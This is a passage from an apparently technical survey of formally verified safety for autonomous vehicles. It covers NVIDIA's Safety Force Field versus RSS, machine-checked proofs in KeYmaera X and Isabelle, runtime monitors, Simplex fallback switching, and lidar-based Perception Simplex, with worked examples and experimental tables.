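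Suppose a person who can run at 3 m/s is standing 2 metres from the car's path. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² must slow to about 12 km/h to be able to stop before the person reaches its path. Driving past a busy pavement this way would be very slow. The calculation also has to end when the car stops, because a person who kept running could eventually reach any stationary car.

At blind corners and around parked vehicles, SFF adds imaginary road users wherever real ones could reasonably be, moving no faster than they reasonably would. NVIDIA also describes a separate check, Last Safe Arrival, which doesn't assume that pedestrians have seen the car before they are in its path. If someone comes out of a hidden place faster than SFF's speed limits allow, the claimed sets may already overlap, in which case the invariant doesn't hold at the start.

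### From an overlap to a corrected command

SFF limits steering and acceleration together. If u is the planner's command, u_s the safety procedure's command and f the resulting change in the ego vehicle's state, the condition for each overlap is

(∂ρ/∂x_A)·f(x_A, u) ≤ (∂ρ/∂x_A)·f(x_A, u_s).

The planner's command must reduce the overlap at least as fast as the safety procedure would. Suppose the procedure is to brake at 5 m/s² without steering, and each degree of steering away from the other car reduces the overlap as much as 2 m/s² of braking. The car may brake at 5 m/s², at 3 m/s² while steering one degree away, or at 1 m/s² while steering two degrees away. If the planner commands the car to hold its speed and go straight, the module can substitute the closest permitted command. A car on the other side would add another limit, which might rule out the two steering options.

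NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample*, part of its developer documentation, plots these limits as an image with steering on one axis and acceleration on the other. Safe commands are green and unsafe ones red, and circles mark the command before and after correction. In one of the two built-in scenarios, two vehicles cut in ahead of the ego vehicle. Only the ego vehicle corrects its commands, so the demonstration does not meet the theorem's condition that everybody complies.

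The module's default settings omit some of the margins that a real car needs. According to NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Workflow*, the default claimed set comes from holding the steering wheel and braking. Expanding the sets to allow for reaction time and imprecise control is optional and off by default. The module considers obstacles within 120 metres. If two oncoming cars are each travelling at 88 km/h and brake at 5 m/s², their claimed sets meet when the cars are 120 metres apart. At higher speeds, the module would detect the overlap too late. The documentation labels this release for test and development only.

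Errors in perception affect every claimed set. Nistér and colleagues propose using the cautious end of each measurement's confidence interval, such as the shortest plausible distance. They also propose running the calculation separately for three perception systems and allowing only commands that pass in at least two of the three. This vote helps when one system misses a car, but not when two miss the same one.

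### Pushing into a congested lane

NVIDIA's main example in favour of SFF is a car edging diagonally into a slow, crowded lane. Its front corner is just ahead of a car in that lane, and its rear corner is beside that car but still in the old lane. The two cars overlap both lengthwise and sideways, so a model that requires a safe distance in at least one direction rejects the manoeuvre. But the cars do not touch, and at walking pace each needs only a few centimetres to stop, so their claimed sets need not intersect.

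Nistér and colleagues do not name RSS here, but the description fits RSS's definition of a dangerous situation. The objection is good because drivers in traffic jams merge like this all the time. NVIDIA illustrates it with a drawing but gives no measurements of how often each model blocks a merge. SFF is more flexible, but Ng says that checking the full volumes takes more computing power than treating the two directions separately.

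A few days after NVIDIA announced SFF, Mobileye replied with *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019), which calls SFF a "close replica" of RSS with new names, such as "safety procedure" for "proper response". The post doesn't discuss the diagonal merge, though it does claim that RSS also defines proper responses for roads without a clear structure. It objects that NVIDIA never fully specified the safety procedure and gave only one simple example. A car that followed that example would, in Mobileye's opinion, be of little practical use.

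NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered the next day. According to Baumer's *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO* (2019), he said both companies use mathematics to keep a car from causing accidents, but by different methods. He did not go into the technical details.

Mobileye is right that the two models have a lot in common. Both assume limits on other people's braking, allow for hidden road users and guarantee only that the car will not cause a collision. NVIDIA's paper also uses the RSS slogan that right of way is given, not taken. The complaint about the safety procedure is also fair for anyone building the system, because the introduction gives no braking values. The proof holds without them, since it covers any procedure under which claimed sets do not grow.

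Besides geometry, the models differ in how they treat traffic rules. RSS uses priority to decide who must brake at a junction. SFF ignores priority, traffic lights and lane markings when it checks for a collision, and leaves them to another part of the software. Its check therefore still works if the car misreads a traffic light. But a car that obeys SFF could drive into a junction, stop and block everyone, because SFF always allows standing still.

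Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, express both SFF and RSS as games between two drivers. In the SFF version, the drivers may choose only from their safety procedures, and a state is unsafe if any pair of choices leads to a collision. In the RSS version, each driver has one fixed response, and a state is unsafe if the cars would collide both lengthwise and sideways. Although most of the team worked at NVIDIA, they criticise both models for rigidly assuming that people follow a prescribed response in dangerous situations, and for taking little account of context such as fog or ice. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) uses the same mathematical framework.

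### An independent version in a simulator

NVIDIA did not publish its SFF code, so Suk, Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University wrote their own for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator (*Rationale-aware Autonomous Driving Policy utilizing Safety Force Field implemented on CARLA Simulator*, 2022). They trained a neural network to predict each vehicle's acceleration in two directions and built the claimed sets from those predictions. They used the safety potential to control the car's acceleration directly, not as a monitor, while a separate controller kept the car near the centre of its lane.

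They tested this planner in a small simulated town with nine crossroads and 50 other vehicles. At higher aggression levels, those vehicles more often ignored traffic lights and cars beside them. The researchers ran every planner 50 times at each level, and each run ended after 5,000 time steps or when the ego vehicle was in a collision. The table gives the average number of destinations reached per run, then the average number of steps without an accident.

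| Aggression of other traffic | CARLA autopilot | RSS | SFF-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92; 1,690 | 0.30; 2,115 | 1.40; 2,495 |
| Low | 0.86; 1,506 | 0.40; 2,427 | 1.36; 2,287 |
| Intermediate | 0.78; 1,436 | 0.26; 2,173 | 1.24; 2,050 |
| High | 0.52; 1,332 | 0.44; 2,594 | 1.00; 1,886 |

The SFF-based planner reached two to five times as many destinations as RSS. It also went longer without an accident in calm traffic, but RSS did better on that measure at the other three traffic levels. A car that makes little progress meets fewer dangerous situations, so the two measures have to be read together. The RSS results may be poor evidence of how the full model performs, because the open-source RSS library for CARLA implements only part of it.

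Neither version came close to the collision-free driving that the proofs guarantee under their assumptions. An average of 2,495 steps means that at least 26 of the 50 SFF runs in the calmest traffic ended in a collision. These collisions don't contradict the SFF theorem, because the other vehicles did not follow SFF and nobody had proved that the network's claimed sets never grow. The experiment tested a planner inspired by SFF, so it doesn't show how well SFF works as a monitor.

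### What NVIDIA says about SFF today

In March 2019, VentureBeat reported that SFF was a new component of DRIVE AV, NVIDIA's driving software. The name no longer appears in NVIDIA's main product descriptions, including its DRIVE AV page and *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, or in its vehicle safety report of March 2025. The DRIVE AV page lists "predictive collision avoidance", with emergency braking, evasive steering and detection of threats all around the car. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks.

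A 2026 NVIDIA post republished by Self Driving Cars 360 describes the current guardrails as deterministic and rule-based, giving automatic emergency braking and collision warning as examples. Testing still uses some related mathematics. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes software that analyses simulated drives after they finish and uses the same kind of two-driver game as Leung and colleagues to work out which obstacles matter for safety.

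SFF may still be part of the collision avoidance software under another name, since the functions on the DRIVE AV page resemble what SFF was designed to do. But NVIDIA does not say so, and automatic braking and evasive steering do not require claimed sets.

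## Machine-checked proofs and monitors derived from them

Most of the proofs so far are on paper, and several contain mistakes, such as the RSS distance that is too short for a rear car with better brakes. A proof assistant is a program that catches many such mistakes. The user writes the definitions, assumptions and theorem in a formal language, and the program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff used the proof assistant Isabelle in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*. Isabelle checks every step with a small logical core, so a bug outside that core can make a proof fail but should not make Isabelle accept an invalid one.

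The user also has to write down every assumption, because the program has no built-in facts about cars. If a proof relies on the front car never reversing, the theorem has to include that condition. Hasuo pointed out in 2022 that the existing mathematical proofs of RSS rules had not been machine-checked, and he expected people to make errors in proofs for complicated driving scenarios. No fully automatic tool had suited the problem in an earlier trial, so he recommended provers that a person guides.

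### A braking car in differential dynamic logic

Driving software makes decisions at separate moments, but the car moves continuously in between. Differential dynamic logic (dL) describes both in one program, which can contain differential equations as well as ordinary commands. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, illustrate it with a car at position p, driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at position o. Each cycle has three parts:

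1. **Control.** The car either brakes at B or accelerates at A. It may accelerate only if a test passes.
2. **Disturbance.** The model adds an unknown amount d, between d_min and d_max, to the car's acceleration. This could stand for a slope or a gust of wind.
3. **Motion.** The car moves according to p′ = v and v′ = a + d for any length of time up to T, without reversing.

In dL, the whole program is

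((accelerate ∪ brake); disturb; move)*.

The symbol ∪ means "either one", the semicolon means "then", and the star means "repeat any number of times". The safety theorem has the form

start → [((accelerate ∪ brake); disturb; move)*] p < o.

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". If the starting condition holds, the car is still short of the obstacle after any number of cycles, no matter which permitted choices it makes or which disturbances occur within their limits.

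The weakest braking the car can count on is b = B − d_max. The starting condition is o − p > v²/2b, and the test for accelerating is

o − p > vT + ½(A + d_max)T² + (v + (A + d_max)T)²/2b.

This is the Simplex look-ahead with the disturbance added. For a car at 20 m/s, with B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and a cycle of at most 0.1 seconds, the look-ahead requires 42.8 metres without the disturbance. A disturbance of up to 1 m/s² raises this to 53.5 metres.

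A prover cannot work through the loop one cycle at a time, because the loop has no fixed number of cycles. The loop rule replaces it with three smaller tasks. The user supplies an invariant J and proves that

- the starting condition implies J;
- J implies safety;
- J → [one cycle] J.

For this car, J can be the starting condition, o − p > v²/2b. The first task is then trivial, and the other two follow the earlier proof for a car and a wall, with b as the car's guaranteed braking. The motion can last any time up to T, so the proof also covers cycles of irregular length within that limit.

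No program can automatically prove every true theorem of this kind, so KeYmaera X users combine automatic search with steps they choose themselves. Finding J is often the hardest of these steps.

### Checking that the car still behaves like the model

The theorem covers everything the model can do, but a real car might do something else. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, turns the proved model into a condition that software can check while the car drives. It compares two successive measured states and asks whether the model has any run that leads from the first to the second:

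⟨one cycle⟩ (position, speed and the other variables have their newly measured values).

The angle brackets mean "after some possible run". During development, the prover simplifies this formula until only arithmetic remains, with no program or differential equations. It cannot finish the proof because nobody knows the measurements yet. In the car, the software fills in the measurements and evaluates the formula. If the car started safely and the check has passed in every cycle, the model could have reached the car's present state, so the safety theorem applies to that state.

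ModelPlex produces two kinds of monitor. The controller monitor checks the command. For the braking car, it accepts an acceleration of A if the test above holds, and it accepts braking if the gap exceeds the braking distance. The model monitor compares the resulting position and speed with the solution of the differential equations.

Suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s and the disturbance is between −1 and 1 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, its speed should be between 19.4 and 19.6 m/s. If the sensors report 19.7 m/s, the car has slowed at only 3 m/s², perhaps because the road is icy, and no run of the model produces that speed. The model monitor detects this only after the cycle ends. The car can still brake, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will stop in time.

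Evaluating a formula in the car takes much less computation than building the prediction sets used in online verification. However, engineers have to choose a model in advance, and the derived formula can be stricter than that model, in which case it rejects some safe behaviour.

Fulton and Platzer apply both checks to a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error. While the model monitor passes, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. They prove that a policy learned this way never leaves the safe states if the equations are accurate. When the model monitor fails, the learner may choose any action, because no action is then proven safe. A refined version rewards the learner for returning to states that fit the model. This approach suits training in a simulator better than driving on a public road, where braking is usually a safer default.

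### VeriPhy: from the model to machine code

Somebody still has to program the monitor, and computers round their numbers, whereas the proof uses exact ones. A set of tools called VeriPhy covers these last steps:

1. Engineers write the model in dL and prove it safe in KeYmaera X.
2. ModelPlex derives the monitor's conditions from the proved model.
3. VeriPhy replaces exact arithmetic with machine arithmetic that remains sound despite rounding.
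4. It compiles the monitor and its fallback action to machine code. It also produces a chain of formal proofs that whatever this code does is something the model allows.

The chain of proofs does not cover the planner. VeriPhy's first test used a slow robot that moved in a straight line and could set its speed directly. If its top speed was V and a cycle lasted at most T, the robot could keep moving only while it was a distance of at least TV from its destination.

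In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied the same tools to a car that steers and accelerates in the driving simulator AirSim. Their monitor checks how well the car follows waypoints. Each waypoint has a position, the curvature of the path leading to it and a permitted range of speeds. No car follows an arc exactly, so a tolerance ε widens the path into a band.

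Two theorems were proved in KeYmaera X. The safety theorem guarantees that whenever the car is within ε of the waypoint, its speed is within the permitted range. The progress theorem guarantees that a car still moving towards a waypoint ahead of it can reach the waypoint at a permitted speed, using only accelerations that the monitor accepts.

The safety proof took 279 manual interactions and about 54,000 steps that KeYmaera X filled in automatically. The progress proof took 589 manual interactions and about 226,000 automatic steps. KeYmaera X can replay the safety proof in 23 seconds and the progress proof in 73. For part of the invariant, the researchers first tried the condition that the car has enough distance left to slow to the speed limit. This condition was not inductive, so they had to generalise it by hand.

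They drove three simulated courses with several steering controllers and with amateur human drivers. The table shows how often the checks failed for the controller with the lowest overall failure rate, with a 1-metre tolerance, and how often the model check failed for the human drivers.

| Course | Average speed | Controller check failed | Model check failed | Model check failed, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
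| Rectangle | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% | 48% |

There were no safety violations. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the two slow courses. On the fast course, the car's movement did not fit the model in two thirds of the checks, so the evidence of safety there comes from testing, not the proof. A larger tolerance would make the checks pass more often, but the car would then need a wider clear path.

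The guarantee also does not cover collision avoidance. It shows that the car follows its waypoints, but somebody else has to make sure the path between them is clear. It assumes perfect sensing, although engineers can enlarge the tolerance to allow for limited errors. Faulty sensors, steering or brakes can invalidate it. The researchers had not yet tested this monitor on a physical vehicle.

In 2018, Rizaldi and co-workers instead verified a motion planner itself in Isabelle. They dealt with rounding errors in detail, but their planner had to avoid only one stationary object.

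### What two provers found in the RSS proof

Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X to formalise RSS in *Slow Down, Move Over*. Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff formalised it in Isabelle, modelling each car as a process that runs in parallel with the others. In each step of their model, time advances by any interval shorter than the response time, and each car can have any acceleration that RSS allows.

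Both groups arrived at essentially the same invariant. The original proof has to allow for periods when the gap is below the RSS distance d_min. The mechanised proofs use a shorter distance that the gap never falls below:

x_f − x_r ≥ v_r²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f,

where x_f and x_r are the positions of the front and rear cars, and the rear car must also still be behind the front one. This is the RSS distance with the response time set to zero. In the earlier example, where the front car brakes just as the gap reaches d_min, the rear car starts braking with exactly this much room, 39.1 metres.

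The induction then needs only two cases. If the gap is at least d_min, the rear car can do anything within its limits for one response time without breaking the invariant. If the gap is smaller, the rear car brakes at b_r or harder, which also preserves the invariant. The proof no longer has to track when a dangerous period began.

Crisafulli and colleagues also found a gap in the original argument. Its conclusion that two cars did not collide during an interval relies on the front car being ahead at the beginning and at the end. But in between, the rear car could pass through the front car's position and fall behind again, as in the earlier example of a rear car with better brakes. The argument also needs extra care at the moment a car stops, because the car's deceleration suddenly drops to zero.

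The RSS theorem is still true under its own assumptions. A careful reader can fill the gap in its proof without a machine, as Hasuo does on paper by comparing the two cars' speeds throughout the manoeuvre. A proof assistant requires this care. Strauss and Mitsch's theorem, for example, lists b_r < b_f among its conditions, so an engineer who enters a b_r higher than b_f can see that the theorem doesn't apply.

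Another criticism, from Crisafulli and colleagues, is that the original proof does not distinguish the response time from the interval at which the software samples the traffic. The response time is a property of the car, and engineers have to choose it well. Once they have, the proof should work for every sufficiently short sampling interval, as the proof by Crisafulli and colleagues does.

The amount of work varied a lot between the parts of RSS:

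| Theorem in Isabelle | Work reported |
|---|---|
| Two cars in one lane | 700 lines of proof |
| Any number of cars in one lane | About 100 more lines |
| Two cars with a shorter safe distance | About 200 lines longer than the basic proof |
| Sideways distances | 64 separate cases |

The extension to many cars was straightforward, but the extension to sideways movement was the hardest proof in the project, although the RSS paper presented both as straightforward. A car can go from drifting left to drifting right without a pause, whereas it has to stop before it can reverse, which is why Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways case for future work. The Isabelle proof covers this case, and the same theorem can be used to keep a car in its lane by treating the lane's edges as stationary neighbours. None of the four theorems covers the RSS rule that combines lengthwise and sideways distances.

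### Shorter distances and verified controllers

The shorter safe distance, like the one from Sidorenko and colleagues, depends on the acceleration the car actually chooses. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s, 32 metres apart, with the same half-second response time and braking of 4 and 8 m/s² as before. RSS requires 40.4 metres, so the rear car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more. The new rule requires only 29.9 metres if the rear car brakes at 2 m/s², so it may brake that gently instead. Crisafulli and colleagues proved this rule safe. It should also reduce the alternation between braking and accelerating that a strict threshold can cause.

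Strauss and Mitsch, on the other hand, proved that the original RSS distance is the shortest safe distance. If the gap is any smaller, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. The two results are compatible because their worst case includes a rear car that accelerates as hard as it can during its response time. A car that rules out such acceleration can safely drive closer.

Strauss and Mitsch had to help KeYmaera X with the arithmetic in these proofs. A known algorithm can in principle decide every inequality involved, but it would take far too long, so they split the inequalities into smaller lemmas, matching each term of the safe distance with a term of the equations of motion. They also proved safety and optimality for two cars driving towards each other.

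Their theorems cover every controller that stays within the RSS limits, but a real program has to pick one acceleration. They therefore use a refinement proof to show that every state a specific controller can reach is one that the general model can also reach, so the controller inherits the safety theorem. They then translate the controller into Python. They prove by hand that the translation preserves safety, but this proof treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact, whereas VeriPhy accounts for the rounding.

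When a controller has a bug, the refinement proof fails but doesn't necessarily reveal the cause. Strauss and Mitsch simulated a rear car whose controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have started braking. The ModelPlex check failed at that step and identified the violated condition, and the rear car later ran into the front one. Braking when the check failed would have prevented the collision, but in this experiment the check only reported the fault and did not trigger braking.

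The program logic of Hasuo and colleagues covers much more complicated manoeuvres, such as crossing two lanes to stop on the hard shoulder, but with less machine checking. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* describes the logic as formal specification with partial calculations in Mathematica, a program for symbolic mathematics, so a proof assistant does not check every step. Deriving the conditions also takes a lot of work. The manoeuvre has four stages, and the first alone, getting ready to merge, has four alternative responses, each with its own starting condition.

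### Proving the switch to the fallback and back

An RSS rule fits the Simplex design well. The proper response becomes the baseline controller, and the RSS condition tells the decision module when to switch. But a proof that the response is safe doesn't automatically make the whole system safe, because the system also has to change controllers at the right moments. Eberhart and colleagues extended the program logic to prove this, using statements with five parts:

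A : [P] α [Q] : G.

If the program α starts in a state satisfying P, then the guarantee G holds as long as the assumption A does, and Q holds when α ends. The earlier logic combined assumptions about other traffic and guarantees about the ego vehicle in one condition. Separating them lets engineers prove what is still guaranteed when a stronger assumption fails.

The proof has to establish four things about switching:

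1. While the planner drives, the switching condition alone must ensure safety, because the proof assumes nothing else about the planner.
2. When that condition fails, the baseline controller's starting condition must still hold.
3. When the baseline controller hands back control, the planner's switching condition must hold again.
4. The system must not switch back and forth forever.

Eberhart and colleagues use a form of hysteresis, with different margins for switching away from the planner and returning to it. In the example with an RSS distance of 40.4 metres, the module might switch away when the gap falls to 41.4 metres and return only when the gap exceeds the current RSS distance by 3 metres.

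Margins make rapid switching less likely but don't guarantee that it ends. The researchers give two ways to guarantee this. The first uses a counter to keep the baseline controller in charge for the rest of the manoeuvre after a fixed number of switches. The second uses a timer to keep the baseline controller active for a minimum period each time and to prevent any return to the planner after a deadline. Both methods limit how long the planner can be useful, so the switch limit shouldn't be too low or the deadline too early.

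The published theorem for the layered system, which tries to reach the hard shoulder and falls back on ordinary RSS, is a partial correctness result. It covers safety throughout and the car's position if the manoeuvre ends, but it does not prove that the manoeuvre ends. The counter or the timer has to ensure that it does.

Eberhart and colleagues also simulated the layered system with a prototype planner from Mazda. There were no collisions, and the ego vehicle reached the shoulder in every run where the other vehicles kept a constant speed. In one of the harder runs, the ego vehicle was accelerating to merge in front of another car when a third car braked for half a second. Ordinary RSS took over, slowed the ego vehicle, and then returned control, and the ego vehicle completed the original merge. When the third car braked for two seconds instead, merging in front was no longer safe, so the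 ego vehicle merged behind the other car and still reached the shoulder.

### Deriving the switch-back condition in Event-B

The Event-B study modelled the same design in stages. Event-B is a method in which engineers start with a very simple model and add detail through refinement. For every addition, its software generates proof obligations, which are statements that the user has to prove before the new model counts as a correct refinement. For the last stage of the manoeuvre, stopping at a chosen place on the shoulder, the researchers used three models:

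1. The first contains only the car's position and speed. Its main invariant is that the remaining distance is at least the braking distance.
2. The second adds the planner, the baseline controller and the decision module.
3. The third adds the baseline controller's actual manoeuvre, which is to hold its speed for a calculated time and then brake.

The researchers found the condition under which the module may return control to the planner while trying to prove one of the obligations. The second model requires that whenever the planner is in control, the car could accelerate fully for one cycle and still stop in time. Because the module chooses the next cycle's controller while the current cycle is still running, it has to look two cycles ahead.

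At 20 m/s, with acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of 5 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the car needs 42.8 metres of room if the module looks one cycle ahead and 45.7 metres if it looks two cycles ahead. If the module returned control to the planner at 43 metres, the car could have too little room one cycle later. An ordinary Simplex module does not need to look the second cycle ahead if it can inspect the planner's command before the car carries it out.

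In the Event-B model, the module switches from the planner to the other controller when the two-cycle condition fails, and switches back when it holds. Because both switches use the same threshold, the safety proof does not rule out rapid switching between the two controllers. Adding the margins of Eberhart and colleagues would be sensible.

The researchers applied the same three steps to a lane change behind another vehicle, assuming that the other vehicle keeps a constant speed and that the change takes a fixed time. They had to prove every obligation by hand because the tool's automatic provers handled real numbers poorly. They did not model sensor errors, but suggest adding safety margins to account for them.

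### What the prover takes on trust

A prover checks whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the theorem is the one the user intended. For example, when the gap is too short, RSS allows the front car any acceleration of at least −b_f, but the formulas for this condition in the printed article by Strauss and Mitsch omit the minus sign. This is presumably a misprint, because the article's text describes the condition correctly.

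But KeYmaera X would accept a proof of either version. With b_f = 8 m/s², the theorem without the minus sign would be true but almost useless, because it covers only front cars that are stationary or accelerate at 8 m/s² or more whenever the rear car gets too close. Another misprint, a missing ρ² in the safe distance, makes the distance too short for response times above one second. KeYmaera X would have rejected that version because the theorem would be false. So someone has to read the definitions and assumptions in the checked file, even if nobody reads the proof.

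The prover also can't check whether the model describes real driving. Most of these models assume that a braking car slows at a fixed minimum rate or faster. Strauss and Mitsch note that modelling tyre friction would remove the simple formulas for the car's motion and require more advanced proof methods. The more realistic model would still need measurements to support it.

ModelPlex can detect some differences between the model and the road, but only if they show up in the sensor readings. Suppose the braking car's sensor places the obstacle 10 metres too far away and reports a gap of 55 metres when the real gap is 45. The controller monitor allows the car to accelerate, because 55 metres is more than the required 53.5. The model monitor passes too, since the obstacle appears stationary and the car moves as the equations predict. But with the worst permitted disturbance, the car already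 needs 50 metres to stop. Engineers would have to compare the sensor's readings with an independent measurement of the distance to discover the error.

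## When the assumptions are false

If an assumption behind one of the induction proofs fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the vehicle. The vehicle may have started outside the safe states, or it may leave them during a cycle without the monitor detecting it. The fallback manoeuvre may still work, since the proofs allow for a worst case that seldom happens, but they no longer guarantee that it will.

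### Obstacles the monitor does not see

A monitor can keep a safe distance only from obstacles that the perception software reports. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at up to 5 m/s², and its perception software does not detect a stationary lorry until it is 25 metres away. Until then, the monitor correctly checks every obstacle on its list in every cycle. But the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at 44 km/h even if it brakes immediately.

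*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control with public investigation reports. In three of them, the system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (an impact-absorbing cushion) in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, it changed its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The review describes how the systems responded, not necessarily what caused the crashes. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues) cites a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, which attributed 21 per cent directly to perception errors. Perception may have contributed indirectly to another 53 per cent.

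Running a second copy of the same detector helps if a processor fails, but the second copy will miss any lorry that the first one misses. Different programs can also fail together. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, warns that shared internal representations and training data can cause this. The supervisor built by Moller and colleagues has its own processor, but it is designed to take its list of surrounding objects from the driving software it supervises. It does not yet have a collision check, and once it does, the check will miss any pedestrian who is not on that list.

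### A simple detector with known limits

Certified control deals with this problem by making the planner submit sensor evidence. Perception Simplex instead gives the monitor its own detector, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. The usual software, which includes neural networks, drives the car. A separate safety layer checks the lidar data for obstacles and brakes if the networks have missed one that the car could hit.

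Bansal and colleagues keep the detector simple by leaving out everything that braking doesn't require. The detector doesn't need to tell a cyclist from a lamp post, because the car must avoid both. It can ignore anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle. It may also report an obstacle as closer than it is, which only causes some needless braking. Reporting it as further away is dangerous, so that error must have a known maximum, which the monitor can subtract from every reported distance.

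The detector uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar sends out a stack of beams at different angles. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes hits the road, and works upwards, calculating the slope of the line from each reflection to the next. On a flat road the slope is zero. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, the algorithm marks the reflection as part of an obstacle.

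If two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface, the line between the reflections has a slope of 90 degrees. The slope therefore goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, at least one of which is 45 degrees or more. This is far above the threshold, so the algorithm always detects the obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, as can happen with a low object far away, detection depends on the exact angles.

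In simplified form, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + c. With made-up values of k = 0.01 and c = 10 centimetres, it is certain to detect an obstacle 50 centimetres high from 40 metres away, but one 30 centimetres high only from 20 metres. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 40 metres from 72 km/h and within 20 metres from 51 km/h. If a regulation set a minimum height for everything on the road, engineers could calculate a top speed at which the car would always detect an obstacle in time to stop.

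The guarantee depends on several physical conditions:

- The lidar beams must return. Fog, smoke, dust and rain can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. With the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, this means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. With the same lidar, the nearest such point is 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need other sensors.
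- The obstacle's surface must rise more steeply than the 10-degree threshold.
- The data must be complete and up to date.

Engineers can measure these conditions, whereas nobody can write a similar list for a neural network. But the car also has to detect when the conditions fail. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues cut the lidar's range to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. A 75-metre range then falls to 7.5 metres in haze, which is enough to stop from about 31 km/h. In dense fog it falls to 75 centimetres, so no beam from the main lidar reaches the road and the guarantee doesn't hold at any speed. Bansal and colleagues leave fog detection to other methods.

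### Safety checks that use learned outputs

Perception Simplex can only respond with a full stop, and it has no information about where the lanes are, so it may stop for something harmless at the side of the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce these stops by letting the safety layer and the learned software exchange information.

In one approach, the safety layer sends the planner the obstacle it missed and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise the car brakes. The proof is short because every action the car carries out either has passed the check or is the verified braking action.

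The car must start in the recovery region, as in any Simplex design. However, the theorem as printed shows only that the chosen action satisfies the safety constraints in the current cycle. The constraints must also ensure that a planner's action leaves the car inside the recovery region.

In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer's response to an obstacle that the learned detector missed depends on the learned software's estimate of the lane boundaries. The safety layer brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle if it is in a neighbouring lane, and does nothing if it is further away. Safety standards normally prohibit a verified component from relying on a learned output, but Bansal and colleagues allow it if that output neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. They don't let the safety layer use an earlier processing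 stage that feeds the detector, because one error there could cause errors in both.

Under this rule, a failure of the obstacle detector alone still cannot cause an accident. If the lane estimate is wrong too, the safety layer may think that an obstacle straight ahead is in the next lane. The risk then depends on three probabilities: f₁ that the lane error causes a failure by itself, f₂ that the missed obstacle does so without a safety layer, and f₃ that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both learned outputs are wrong, the probability of a failure is

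- f₁ with Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

The researchers call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on f₁, f₂ and f₃. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three probabilities are 20, 56 and 92 per cent. The researchers also correctly point out that neither design guarantees safety when both outputs are wrong, but a car with Perception Simplex would still be safer in that case.

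It therefore matters how often the obstacle detections and lane estimates are wrong at the same time. In the experiments, a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produced both from the same camera and lidar data. The independence rule only forbids one output from depending on the other, so both may still depend on the same faulty features inside the network. Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of shared failure.

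To test the design in the CARLA simulator, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with a stationary obstacle added, as if the network had failed to detect it. Each car drove ten times with the obstacle in its lane and ten times with the obstacle just outside it.

| Car | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane | Average time for completed routes |
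|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Neither protected car completed the route with an obstacle in its lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. TransFuser++ cannot accept new constraints, so the researchers tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan. There, the car changed lanes early enough to complete 29 of 39 runs.

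The lane estimates made the car more useful in this scenario. But the tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic, and the guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and working brakes. The guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, since these leave more room to stop, but not for crossing traffic or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The researchers also assumed correct lane estimates, so the tests do not show what happens when both learned outputs fail.

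### Slopes, bends and ice

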